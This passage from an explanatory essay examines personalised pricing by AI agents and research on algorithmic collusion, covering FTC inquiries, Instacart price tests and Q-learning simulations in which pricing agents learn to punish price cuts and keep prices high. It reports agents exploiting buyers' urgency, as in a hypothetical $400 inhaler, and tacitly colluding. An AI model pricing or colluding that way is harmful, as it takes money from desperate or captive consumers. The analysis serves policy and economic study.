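Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, show that the overall effect of personalised pricing depends on market coverage, the share of potential buyers who buy from one of the sellers. Personalised pricing hurts firms and helps consumers when coverage is high, perhaps because costs are low or there are many sellers, and does the opposite when coverage is low. The intuition is that when coverage is low, many buyers have only one seller worth considering, who can treat them much as a monopolist would.

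Consumers can do worse when only some firms have the data to personalise prices than when every firm personalises or none does. Competition may therefore fail to protect them, because pricing software rarely reaches all sellers at once. In an earlier version of the paper, Rhodes and Zhou (2022) found that consumers gain in the longer run, when firms can enter or leave the market. All these results assume that rivals compete on price, which pricing agents might learn not to do.

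### Using a weakness

High willingness to pay is not a weakness in itself. An audiophile who pays $400 for headphones because he loves music has lost surplus to the seller, but it would be odd to say that the seller exploited a weakness. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the buyer would still accept the price with time to think, full information and a reasonable chance to go elsewhere. The audiophile would, but the traveller with a dying phone probably wouldn't pay $8 if she had an hour to look around.

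In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on undisclosed personalised prices, and most of its examples concern weaknesses in this sense. The examples include higher prices for people who can't easily leave home, are travelling to a funeral, may be having a medical emergency or haven't installed competitors' apps, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Grocery Dive, a trade publication, describes another, in which a shop charges extra for a home-security camera because court filings show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime.

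The obvious objection to the second premise is that sellers and their agents often don't know why a customer accepts a high price. This ignorance makes it harder to say that the seller intended to take advantage of anyone, but a desperate customer pays the same price whether or not the seller knows.

A buyer's weakness doesn't always raise the price. Poverty is a weakness by most standards, but it usually lowers what people can pay. An agent may therefore offer a discount when it detects signs of poverty, unless the buyer has nowhere cheaper to go.

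### Consent and equal treatment

An online shopper gets no hint that a posted price has been set for her. The FTC argues in its proposed statement that people expect posted prices not to depend on who they are, and that this expectation affects where they shop and whether they compare prices. If they knew otherwise, they might use a private browsing window or avoid the shop altogether. Defenders of personalised pricing can point out that somebody who pays $8 has agreed to pay $8, and that market traders have always sized up customers by their clothes and accent without asking permission. But a trader's customer can see the trader looking at her, knows the price is negotiable, and can dress down or walk away.

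ZipRecruiter is an awkward case for both sides. Its customers typed in all the data themselves, so nobody spied on them. But they did it mainly so that the site could match them with suitable applicants, and they probably didn't know the data would also be used to set their prices. Dubé and Misra note that most would never learn that prices differed, because the company didn't post its prices and showed a quote only after registration.

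Consent is also a limited remedy. A buyer who learns that the only seller in town uses her data can't refuse to share it without giving up the purchase.

The complaint about equal treatment is different because being open about prices doesn't remove it. Someone may know why her neighbour pays less and still think it unfair. There is some evidence that many people feel this way. In a September 2025 survey of 2,240 US adults, 72 per cent of those who had used the grocery delivery service Instacart in the past year didn't want it to charge users different prices for any reason (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

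Economists formalize the idea as "no envy", which means nobody should prefer another person's deal to their own. Dubé and Misra note that in their setting only a uniform price satisfies it. In the three-buyer example, this demanding standard rules out selling to the $4 buyer at $4 while the others pay $7, even though the lower price costs the others nothing.

Unequal prices are also very common. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) cites car lots and house sales, where buyers negotiate. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, as calling the use of personal data to charge different prices "ancient and commonplace" in some industries, such as insurance and credit. Insurance is a weaker comparison than it looks, because an insurer uses much of its data to predict what a customer will cost. A bad driver costs more to insure, while the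 charger costs the shop $2 whoever buys it.

### What sellers are known to do

There is good evidence that sellers can personalise prices, but much less evidence that they do. The FTC (2025) published early findings from a staff study of what it called surveillance pricing, based on documents from six companies that supply or advise on pricing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery chains to online casinos. Some tools set prices for whole groups of stores, while others could track mouse movements or abandoned shopping carts and use them to target individual offers. Several suppliers said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent.

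The study's most striking examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop infers that a customer who chooses fast delivery for baby formula is a rushed parent who won't worry much about price. In another, a car dealership labels someone a first-time buyer who may not know the options. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to publishing hypothetical cases in place of "robust factual findings". He was right that the summaries establish little, since they describe what the tools could do but don't measure how many shoppers paid more.

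Evidence about actual prices came later that year from tests on Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the tests, which the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. Volunteers added the same items from the same shop to their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied data complete enough to use.

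Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 per cent of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 per cent on average.

The tests didn't show that these prices were personalised, meaning set using data about each customer. The investigators checked whether customers' characteristics predicted their prices, and found that age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart explained almost none of the variation. This fits Instacart's own account that retailers were running short random tests, in which chance decides who sees which price, and that nobody used personal data to set item prices. The finding doesn't prove that account, because the sample was small, the volunteers weren't representative and the investigators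 could check only the characteristics they had asked about.

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7 per cent of what Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries annually. The $1,200 figure would be realistic if the same family kept landing in the expensive group. If each test reassigns people at random, as Instacart says, a family that overpays one month may underpay the next.

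Random tests don't single out anybody's weakness, but they can still be objectionable. They treat people unequally, and Instacart said in its marketing that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Such tests can also be a step towards personalised pricing, since ZipRecruiter's personal prices came from this kind of test. And a company can charge everyone the same item prices while giving some people personal discounts. Instacart told the investigators that consumer goods companies advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets promotions.

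Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, saying they had left some people "questioning the prices they see" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking as part of its own inquiry. The FTC's October inquiry, which Ferguson now leads as chair, directly questions nine companies that set prices, including Instacart, Delta, United and JetBlue. James reports that they have 45 days to describe the data and tools they use, so their answers weren't yet due in early December. James also reports that the FTC has made no findings against any of them.

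The suspicion that airlines personalise fares remains unproven, and Delta denies doing so. The FTC's questions could help settle the matter because they cover the inputs to prices as well as the prices themselves.

### A student discount, a loyalty penalty and an urgent medicine

The four complaints give different verdicts on familiar cases.

| | Takes more surplus | Uses a weakness | Uses data without consent | Treats people unequally |
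|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student discount | Not from students, perhaps from others | No | No | Yes |
| Loyalty penalty | Depends on the alternative single price | Sometimes | Often unclear | Yes |
| Personal price for an urgent medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the buyer doesn't know | Yes |

Few people think a cinema wrongs anybody by giving students a discount, which suggests that unequal prices alone don't make a sale exploitative. The cinema posts the rule, and students show a card to get the discount, so they know which fact about them affects the price. Other customers lose only if the cinema would otherwise have charged everyone less than the current full price.

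A loyalty penalty is harder to judge. The FTC staff study describes a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy anyway. Suppose the regulars pay $9 and newcomers pay $6. If the pharmacy would charge everyone $9 when limited to one price, the regulars lose nothing and the newcomers get a bargain. If it would charge everyone $7, the regulars are paying $2 extra for their loyalty. Outsiders can't easily find out which price it would choose. It also matters why the regulars stay. Those who haven't noticed that the price went up are much closer to being exploited than those who stay because they like the pharmacist.

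Suppose a father needs an inhaler at night for a child who is having an asthma attack, and only one pharmacy nearby is open. The usual price is $40, but the pharmacy's agent, which has access to his recent searches, quotes $400. He pays, and would have paid more.

All four complaints apply. The main objection to the fifth premise of the critics' argument is that the pharmacy can't have wronged the father, because he accepted the price and is far better off with the inhaler than without it. One answer is that we should compare the price with the $40 he would have paid on an ordinary night, since the pharmacy did nothing to earn the other $360 except recognise that he couldn't refuse. A $10 surcharge to pay for a night pharmacist would be different, because it would reflect the cost of the service.

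Telling him that the agent had used his searches to set the price would at least partly address the complaint about consent, but he would still have nowhere else to go. The pharmacy could instead charge everyone $400 after midnight without using personal data. Everyone would then face the same price, but the pharmacy would still be taking advantage of every parent who came in.

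## Collusion: how Q-learning agents come to punish price cuts

The night pharmacy can charge every parent $400 because no other pharmacy is open. Sellers with rivals can sometimes keep prices high by colluding.

Economists define collusion by the mechanism that keeps prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), whose experiment much of the later work builds on, follows the economist Joseph Harrington in requiring a reward-punishment scheme. Sellers earn high profits as long as they all keep prices high, and a seller that cuts its price faces low prices from its rivals for a while. "Punishment" here means this pattern of prices, which software can produce without a motive. If sellers manage this without communicating or agreeing, the collusion is tacit. High prices alone don't count as collusion, because a seller may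 never have found out that a lower price would earn more.

### When undercutting stops paying

In the umbrella example, both shops earn $20.25 a day at $5.50, and shop A earns $2.53 more on the day it undercuts. Suppose shop B charges the competitive price of $4 from the next day on, so A can do no better than match it. Both then earn $18 a day, so A loses $2.25 a day compared with keeping its price at $5.50.

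Whether the cut was worth it depends on A's patience, or discount factor, δ (delta). This is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. Let *C* be the collusive profit per round, *D* the profit in the round of the price cut (the deviation) and *N* the competitive profit.

- Keeping the price high is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + …, which adds up to *C* / (1 − δ).
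- Cutting the price is worth *D* now and *N* in every later round, or *D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ).

The first amount is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

For the umbrella shops, the right-hand side is 2.53 / 4.78, or about 0.53. If A values a dollar tomorrow at more than 53 cents today, it does better by leaving its price alone.

The standard market in this literature also has two sellers, but uses a demand formula called logit. The share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

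exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The 2 is the quality of each product, and each unit costs 1 to supply. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers, and a smaller number would make more of them switch over a small price gap. The final 1 stands for buying nothing, an outside option of 0.

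| | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 |
| Best one-round undercut | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 |

The condition gives δ ≥ 0.0742 / 0.1888, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40.

Even one round of punishment can make a price cut unprofitable. If both sellers charge the competitive price for one round after a cut and then return to 1.925, the seller that cut its price gains 0.0742 and then loses 0.1146. The cut is therefore unprofitable if δ is at least 0.65, and most of these simulations use 0.95.

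This shows that a reward-punishment scheme can survive once sellers have one, but not how two programs that can't communicate would arrive at it.

### The Q-learning rule

A Q-learning agent's table has an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. The entry estimates all the profit, now and later, that follows from charging that price in that situation. The agent updates an entry with this formula:

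*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

- *s* is the situation the agent was in, usually the prices everyone charged in the previous round, and *a* is the price it chose.
- π is the profit it has just earned.
- *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest entry for any price *a*′ in that situation. It estimates what the agent can earn from then on.
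- δ is the agent's patience.
- α, the learning rate, is the weight the agent gives to the new evidence. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose both shops charged $5.50 yesterday, and shop A's entry for cutting to $4.40 is $380. The agent makes the cut, earns $22.78 and triggers a price war, where its highest entry is $360. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 380 + 0.15 × (22.78 + 0.95 × 360), or $377.72. If B's agent responds the same way every time, the entry falls towards $364.78. Staying at $5.50 is worth $405, so A's agent stops cutting its price. The entry already includes the lost profit, so A's table doesn't need to represent B's strategy.

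To explore, the agent picks a price at random in round *t* with probability ε = exp(−β*t*), and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. β controls how fast exploration fades. At β = 0.000004, the agent still prices at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only 2 per cent after a million.

### Two agents, fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues put two such agents into the logit market. Each could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 situations. With 15 possible prices in each situation, its table had 3,375 entries. The agents had no way to communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

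The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They stopped a session once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, typically after 400,000 to several million rounds.

To measure the outcome, they used a profit gain index:

Δ = (average profit after training − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

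An index of 0 means the agents earn what competing sellers would, and 100 per cent means they earn what a monopolist would. Across the combinations of α and β, the average index ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. It was 85 per cent in the combination the researchers studied most closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. Each agent in that case earned about 0.320 per round, 44 per cent more than at the competitive price.

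Agents reached these profits in different ways. Both settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In the others, each settled on a different price or they repeated a cycle of prices.

Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial. The index fell to 64 per cent with three agents and 56 per cent with four. Early laboratory experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four sellers, although some later ones did. Part of the drop may come from poorer learning, because four agents need tables of over 750,000 entries. When three agents explored more, the index rose to about 75 per cent.

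Collusion was also fairly robust to other changes. The index stayed at 71 per cent when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and at 70 per cent when demand varied at random. A rival that entered and left the market unpredictably hindered collusion most, pushing the index below 60 per cent and making many price cuts profitable.

Two further checks suggest that the agents weren't just bad at competing. Agents with no memory, which can't punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level, as they did in Rawat's simulation, and so did impatient agents. At δ = 0.35, just below the threshold, the index was 16 per cent, and about 12 of those points could come from the coarse price grid alone.

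### A forced price cut

The researchers couldn't tell from high profits alone what kept prices up. After training, they forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

In sessions where both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, one agent was forced to cut its price, and the other then lowered its own by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The first agent kept its price low too, although it was no longer forced to. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

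Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review of the field, that answering one price cut with another may just be ordinary competition. The response is clearer evidence of collusion if it costs the punisher some profit in the short run. By that standard, the results are mixed. From 1.78, the most profitable immediate cut is to about 1.61. A rival interested only in its profit that round would respond with about 1.53, which is close to the learned response of 1.54. But the agents also respond with about 1.54 to a tiny cut to 1.74, even though 1.59 would earn them more that round. The return to high prices is also hard to explain as ordinary competition, although researchers now dispute whether it shows collusion.

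### Sellers that move in turn

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, so each price stayed in place while the rival responded. The products were identical, and all buyers went to the cheaper seller. Each agent saw only its rival's current price and could choose among seven prices from 0 to 1.

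After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits were above a competitive benchmark and neither agent could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, the agents had found the price that maximised their joint profit. When Klein forced one agent to cut its price in these 241 runs, a price war followed that left that agent worse off overall. Within a few rounds, the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

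The result depended on the small number of prices. With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. The agents undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price, and the cycle started again. The same agent always made the jump, while its rival got the sales. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark. In *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, Siegieda reran Klein's set-up to examine the variety of prices and cycles that such averages hide.

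### Why learning takes so long

The most common practical objection is that no business could wait for this training to finish. Training took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, which is 97 years if each round lasts an hour.

One reason is that Q-learning updates only one table entry at a time. It treats 1.51 and 1.54 as unrelated prices, so it learns nothing about one from trying the other.

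den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, identify another reason, using a version with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. With so few options, they could list every possible strategy. Most of the runs that ended in collusion arrived at "win-stay, lose-shift", in which an agent charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. If one agent cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then both return to the high one.

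This strategy can't sustain itself early in training. While both agents explore heavily, their prices are mostly random, so neither reliably punishes the other's price cuts. In the two-price version, the strategy only becomes stable after about 12,300 rounds. By then, most agents have learned to prefer the low price, so they can reach the strategy only if both happen to try the high price in the same round. The probability of that is about 2 per cent per round at first, and less than 0.01 per cent by round 40,000. The agents ended up using the strategy in 41 per cent of runs.

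den Boer and colleagues also question whether the sellers would gain anything. At δ = 0.95, all the profit earned after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to the total value of the business, and during those 165 rounds the agents price almost entirely at random. Even random pricing looks good in this market, because 13 of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 0.172 per round, less than competing does.

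The 165-round figure is a little unfair, because no real firm that reprices hourly would discount the next hour's profit by 5 per cent. But Q-learning can't simply use a more realistic δ. Klein found that performance collapses when δ gets very close to 1, and in the two-price version the share of collusive equilibria falls to zero.

### Early gains, practice runs and faster learners

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection and offered several replies in their original paper. Long before training ends, their agents start to earn more than they would under competitive pricing. Firms could also train agents in a simulation before using them in a real market, as developers do with game-playing programs.

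They tested the second idea by pairing trained agents with new partners. The profit gain index fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what an agent had learned worked only with its old partner. The new pairs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. This makes collusion more practical, but retraining would still take tens of thousands of rounds with real customers. Den Boer and colleagues add that a seller can't learn what its customers want from a simulation, because that information has to come from actual sales.

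The remaining reply was that better algorithms would learn faster, and newer work supports it. In the same logit market, Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how much each price is worth and another chooses the price. The agents can charge any price within a range, and each result also updates their estimates for nearby prices. They explore most where their estimates are least certain.

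These agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, roughly a twentieth of the number Q-learning needs. At one round an hour, 50,000 rounds take about six years. In 36 per cent of the tests, the learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, a price cut typically gained only a few hundredths of a per cent. Frick's method also maximises average profit instead of discounted profit, so it doesn't require choosing δ.

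Six years is still a long time, and Frick's market has perfectly predictable demand and no new competitors. Dorner had already argued that simple simulations leave out most of the difficulties that machine learning runs into in practice. So the objection is weaker than it was, but Frick's result doesn't show that agents could learn to collude in a real market fast enough for a business to accept.

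### A rival that doesn't play along

A seller may also earn less by using a Q-learning agent if its competitor uses something better. den Boer and colleagues tested this with Exp3, a simple, well-known method that chooses prices at random but gives more weight to those that have earned more, and keeps no record of the rival's prices. The researchers set δ at 0.9999, which is realistic for a seller that reprices daily, and applied a version of the profit gain index to all discounted profits, including those earned during training. Two Q-learning agents scored 49 per cent each. When one seller switched to Exp3, its score rose to 62 per cent and the remaining Q-learning agent's fell to 26 per cent. At δ = 0.95, the choice of method made almost no difference.

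That contest started with an untrained agent, but Calvano and colleagues claim that even the best opponent could gain very little by exploiting a fully trained one. In their main experiment, each agent's strategy earned on average only 0.2 per cent less than the best possible response to its partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found much more to exploit. They trained 1,024 pairs, switched off learning and calculated the most profitable way to play against each agent. A single-round undercut failed in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in the original study, but the best long-run plan raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The two teams trained their agents somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. A live agent that kept learning might also adapt to such a rival.

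Mixing different kinds of agent can prevent collusion altogether. When Keppo and colleagues paired a Q-learning agent with a language-model agent, the language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning agent didn't respond to its signals. None of the runs, which lasted up to 1,000 rounds, produced sustained collusion. However, *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that slightly more complex algorithms, which also learn to model other agents' behaviour, can overcome common doubts about whether algorithmic collusion is viable.

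In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that the original result requires both sellers to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings. They think so much coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement. But sellers could also end up with matching software by buying from the same supplier, and several airlines already buy from Fetcherr.

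## Apparent collusion: high prices with no punishment behind them

Suppose both umbrella shops buy the same pricing software and charge $5.50 for years. Each agent may have learned that the other shop responds to a price cut with low prices, or neither may have learned that a cut would raise its profit. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls the collusion genuine if a punishment would follow a price cut, and spurious if the agents are only missing a chance to earn more. Spurious collusion is also called seeming, naive or apparent collusion.

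### How two agents get stuck

Suppose each shop's agent can charge only $4 or $5.50. If both charge $5.50, each earns $20.25 a day. If one cuts its price to $4, it earns $22.50 and the other earns $13.50.

Each agent remembers yesterday's two prices and has a table entry for each price in each situation, and all the entries start at zero. The agents don't explore. They charge the price with the higher entry and toss a coin to break ties. On the day before they take over, shop A charged $4 and shop B charged $5.50.

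1. On day 1 every entry is zero, so both agents toss a coin, and both coins happen to pick $5.50. Each agent earns $20.25 and, with a learning rate of 0.15, raises the entry it used to $3.04.
2. On day 2 the agents are in a new situation, because both shops charged $5.50 yesterday. The entries for this situation are still zero. Both coins pick $5.50 again, and its entry rises to $3.04.
3. On day 3 the situation is the same, but now $5.50 has an entry of $3.04 and $4 has an entry of zero. Nobody tosses a coin. Both agents charge $5.50, and its entry rises to $6.05.
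4. Every later day repeats day 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, the entry for $5.50 climbs towards $405, while the entry for $4 stays at zero.

That zero is badly wrong. If A charged $4, it would earn an extra $2.25 that day, and B's agent would still charge $5.50 the next day, because it has never tried anything else in that situation. A could undercut B every day, and B's agent would not respond.

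Trying $4 once wouldn't fix the error. It would raise A's entry for $4 to only $3.81, partly because each update gives little weight to new evidence and partly because A has barely learned what the following day is worth. A would have to try $4 many times before that price looked better than $5.50.

The agents get stuck in this way if four coin tosses in a row pick $5.50, which has a probability of 1 in 16. They are just as likely to get stuck at $4. Each outcome has a probability of about 10 per cent when less direct routes are included. Otherwise, the shops settle on unequal prices or repeat a cycle.

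### A lower bound on the chance of lock-in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove a general version of this result for any number of sellers and prices. Their agents also remember the last round's prices, but they explore until a deadline and from then on charge whichever price has the highest entry. The sellers lock in a high price if every agent's table meets two conditions at the deadline:

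- The high price has the highest entry, both in the situation the agents are in and in the situation where everyone has just charged the high price.
- In the latter situation, no other price has an entry above the value of earning the high-price profit forever, which is $405 for the umbrella shops.

Both conditions concern what the agents have learned, so they can hold even when undercutting would be profitable. But they must hold for every seller, because a single agent that chooses a different price is enough to change market prices.

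To find out whether learning can produce such tables, Chica and colleagues start with entries of zero and let the agents explore by a method called softmax. Prices with higher entries are more likely to be chosen, and a setting called the temperature controls how much more likely. At a high temperature, the choice is almost random. For *n* identical sellers who stop exploring at round *T*, the probability of lock-in is at least the product, over rounds *t* = 1 to *T* − 1, of

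[1 / (1 + *m* × exp(−*y*ₜ / τₜ))]ⁿ.

Here *m* is the number of other prices available, τₜ is the temperature, and *y*ₜ is a minimum value for the high price's entry if everyone has charged that price so far. In the umbrella example, *y*ₜ is zero in rounds 1 and 2, $3.04 in round 3 and $6.05 in round 4.

With two shops, two prices and two rounds of exploration, the formula gives 1 in 16, the same as the four coin tosses. With 15 prices, it gives 1 in 50,625. More exploration lowers it further. At a temperature of 100, ten rounds of exploration reduce the figure for two prices to about three in a million.

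The true probability may be much higher, because the bound covers only the case where every seller charges the high price in every round of exploration. Chica and colleagues say the bound proves that lock-in can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

The proof applies to any price at which every seller makes a profit, including the competitive one. Which of these prices locks in depends on luck during exploration. The bound is somewhat larger for more profitable prices, but lock-in alone is a weak explanation for agents that end up with high prices nearly every time.

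### High prices without patience or memory

Other researchers have found more systematic ways that poor learning can keep prices high. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, and applied the model to battery operators. The agents saw only past market prices and their own profits, but quickly learned to behave in ways that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated software.

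Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, set up a market in which two agents sold identical products that cost $2 to supply to buyers who would pay up to $10. The agents could choose among 100 prices. They put no weight on future profit, so the threat of being punished with a price war couldn't deter them from undercutting each other. Competition should have pushed the price to just above $2.

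Agents that updated only the entry for the price they had charged settled on prices well above the competitive level. Asker and colleagues then tried agents that also calculated what they would have earned at every other price and updated those entries too. For example, if such an agent charges $7 while its rival charges $8, it also calculates its profit at $6 or $9. These agents quickly reached the competitive price.

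A seller needs a model of demand to make such calculations exactly, but it also helps if the agent knows only that demand doesn't rise with price. If nobody buys at $8, nobody would have bought at $9 either, so the agent can lower both entries. This knowledge reduced prices far more than adding random experiments did. Asker and colleagues expect a sophisticated commercial agent to have it built in, since even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way. Having five sellers instead of two also nearly eliminated the problem.

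### Why high prices can keep coming back

Agents that never stop exploring can still return to high prices repeatedly. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. Their agents have no memory of past prices, so they can't retaliate.

Suppose two agents of this kind both charge a high price. Now and then one of them tries a low price and does well, because its rival's price is still high. Eventually the low price looks better to one agent, so it switches, and the other soon does the same.

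Both agents now charge the low price nearly every round, so the entry for that price quickly falls to reflect its poor profits. They rarely try the high price, so its entry still reflects the good profits from before. The low price's entry soon drops below the high price's, and both agents return to the high price. A chart of their prices would look like a price war followed by a truce.

Banchio and Mantegazza study this in a simple game. Two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pot, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, but both are better off if both contribute. Contributing corresponds to charging a high price. For agents that start with identical tables, and with learning approximated as a continuous process, coupling is impossible if the agents choose at random at least this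 often:

1 − √((2 − *g*) / *g*).

At *g* = 1.2, agents must explore about 18 per cent of the time to reliably avoid the pattern. At *g* = 1.8, where cooperation is more rewarding, they must explore two-thirds of the time, which is far more than a business could afford. Agents that explore less may or may not fall into the pattern, depending on their starting tables. The pattern disappears if the agents update every table entry at the same speed, whether or not they have just used it.

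### Punishment that isn't quite punishment

The agents in the 2020 experiment had memory and patience, and they responded to forced price cuts, but den Boer and colleagues doubt that this response proves collusion. In their version with two prices, about 57 per cent of runs did not end in a collusive equilibrium, in which both agents' strategies punish price cuts and neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. By the end of training, however, both agents charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

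They also construct a pair of strategies that passes the usual test without being a collusive equilibrium. Both sellers charge the high price unless A alone charged the low price in the previous round, in which case both charge the low price. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, B's response looks like a textbook punishment, because B cuts its price in the next round, both prices recover the round after, and A is worse off unless it is very impatient.

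But if B cuts its price, A doesn't respond, so prices stay high only because B hasn't learned to undercut A. Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would reveal that A doesn't punish B. Den Boer and colleagues also want researchers to test lasting price changes and to count how many runs show punishment, because an average across runs can show it even when some runs have none.

### The reply: it depends on how the agents explore

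Calvano and colleagues accept that apparent collusion exists but attribute it to a particular way the algorithms explore. They first argued this in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), in reply to Asker and colleagues, and they test it in their 2023 paper.

Asker and colleagues started their agents with table entries that were far too high. Any price an agent tries earns less than its entry predicted, so the agent lowers that entry and moves on to another price whose entry is still high. The agent therefore explores without random choices, but it stops exploring once some price earns as much as its entry predicts. The agents in the 2020 experiment had neutral starting values and explored at random.

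Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a market like the one Asker and colleagues used, with 15 prices and 1,000 runs for each setting.

| | Entries start too high | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | High prices | Competitive or one price step above |
| Memory, but almost no weight on the future | High prices | Competitive prices |
| Memory and enough patience | High prices | High prices, with over 80 per cent of monopoly profit |

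When the agents explored at random, high prices disappeared if the agents lacked memory or patience, much as in the 2020 experiment. Agents with both memory and patience also punished forced price cuts, but the impatient or memoryless agents with inflated starting values did not.

This is good evidence that prices in the 2020 experiment were not high just because the agents failed to find low ones. It fits less well with the lock-in result of Chica and colleagues, whose tables start at zero, so the initial values can't be too optimistic. But in both cases, once agents have explored long enough to test price cuts many times, a high price persists because of what they have learned about cuts, not because they never tried them.

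The two kinds of collusion can also occur together. When Asker and colleagues gave their agents memory and patience, even those that updated every entry charged more than the competitive price, though significantly less than agents that updated one entry at a time. Comparing them with agents that couldn't respond to past prices suggested that punishment explained only part of the increase. Lambin goes further in a conference talk, arguing that the apparent punishments in this literature are spurious and that high prices come from agents learning at the same time.

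High prices without punishment also seem to depend on sellers using the same software. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested several learning methods that, unlike the Q-learning agents of 2020, keep no record of rivals' prices. Most reached competitive prices. The main exception was the upper confidence bound method, which always picks the price whose profit could plausibly be highest. It makes no random choices, so identical agents can test the same prices at the same time, and neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. Prices fell quickly to the competitive level when sellers used different methods, and the tendency toward high prices was much weaker with more than three sellers.

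### Why the cause matters

A customer who pays $5.50 for an umbrella is equally badly off whether the price is high because the agents punish price cuts or because they overlooked something. Bichler and colleagues cite Abada and co-authors for the view that the harm to consumers comes from the prices, not the mechanism behind them, and they use "algorithmic collusion" for both cases. Using one term is reasonable for measuring harm, but the two cases call for different remedies.

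Better learning tends to eliminate apparent collusion. An agent that explores more, or works out what other prices would have earned, learns that undercutting is profitable. Sellers have some reason to fix the problem themselves, since shop A is missing out on $2.25 a day. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, shows in simulations that some more sophisticated agents exploit seemingly collusive ones, and argues that progress in software may sometimes solve the problem.

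Better learning can make genuine collusion worse. In a version of the 2020 experiment with three agents instead of two, more exploration raised the agents' profits. A regulator who required more exploration without knowing why prices were high could therefore raise them further. A remedy for genuine collusion has to make punishment harder, for example by preventing agents from basing their prices on rivals' past prices. That would not change the prices set by Banchio and Mantegazza's agents, which have no memory of past prices.

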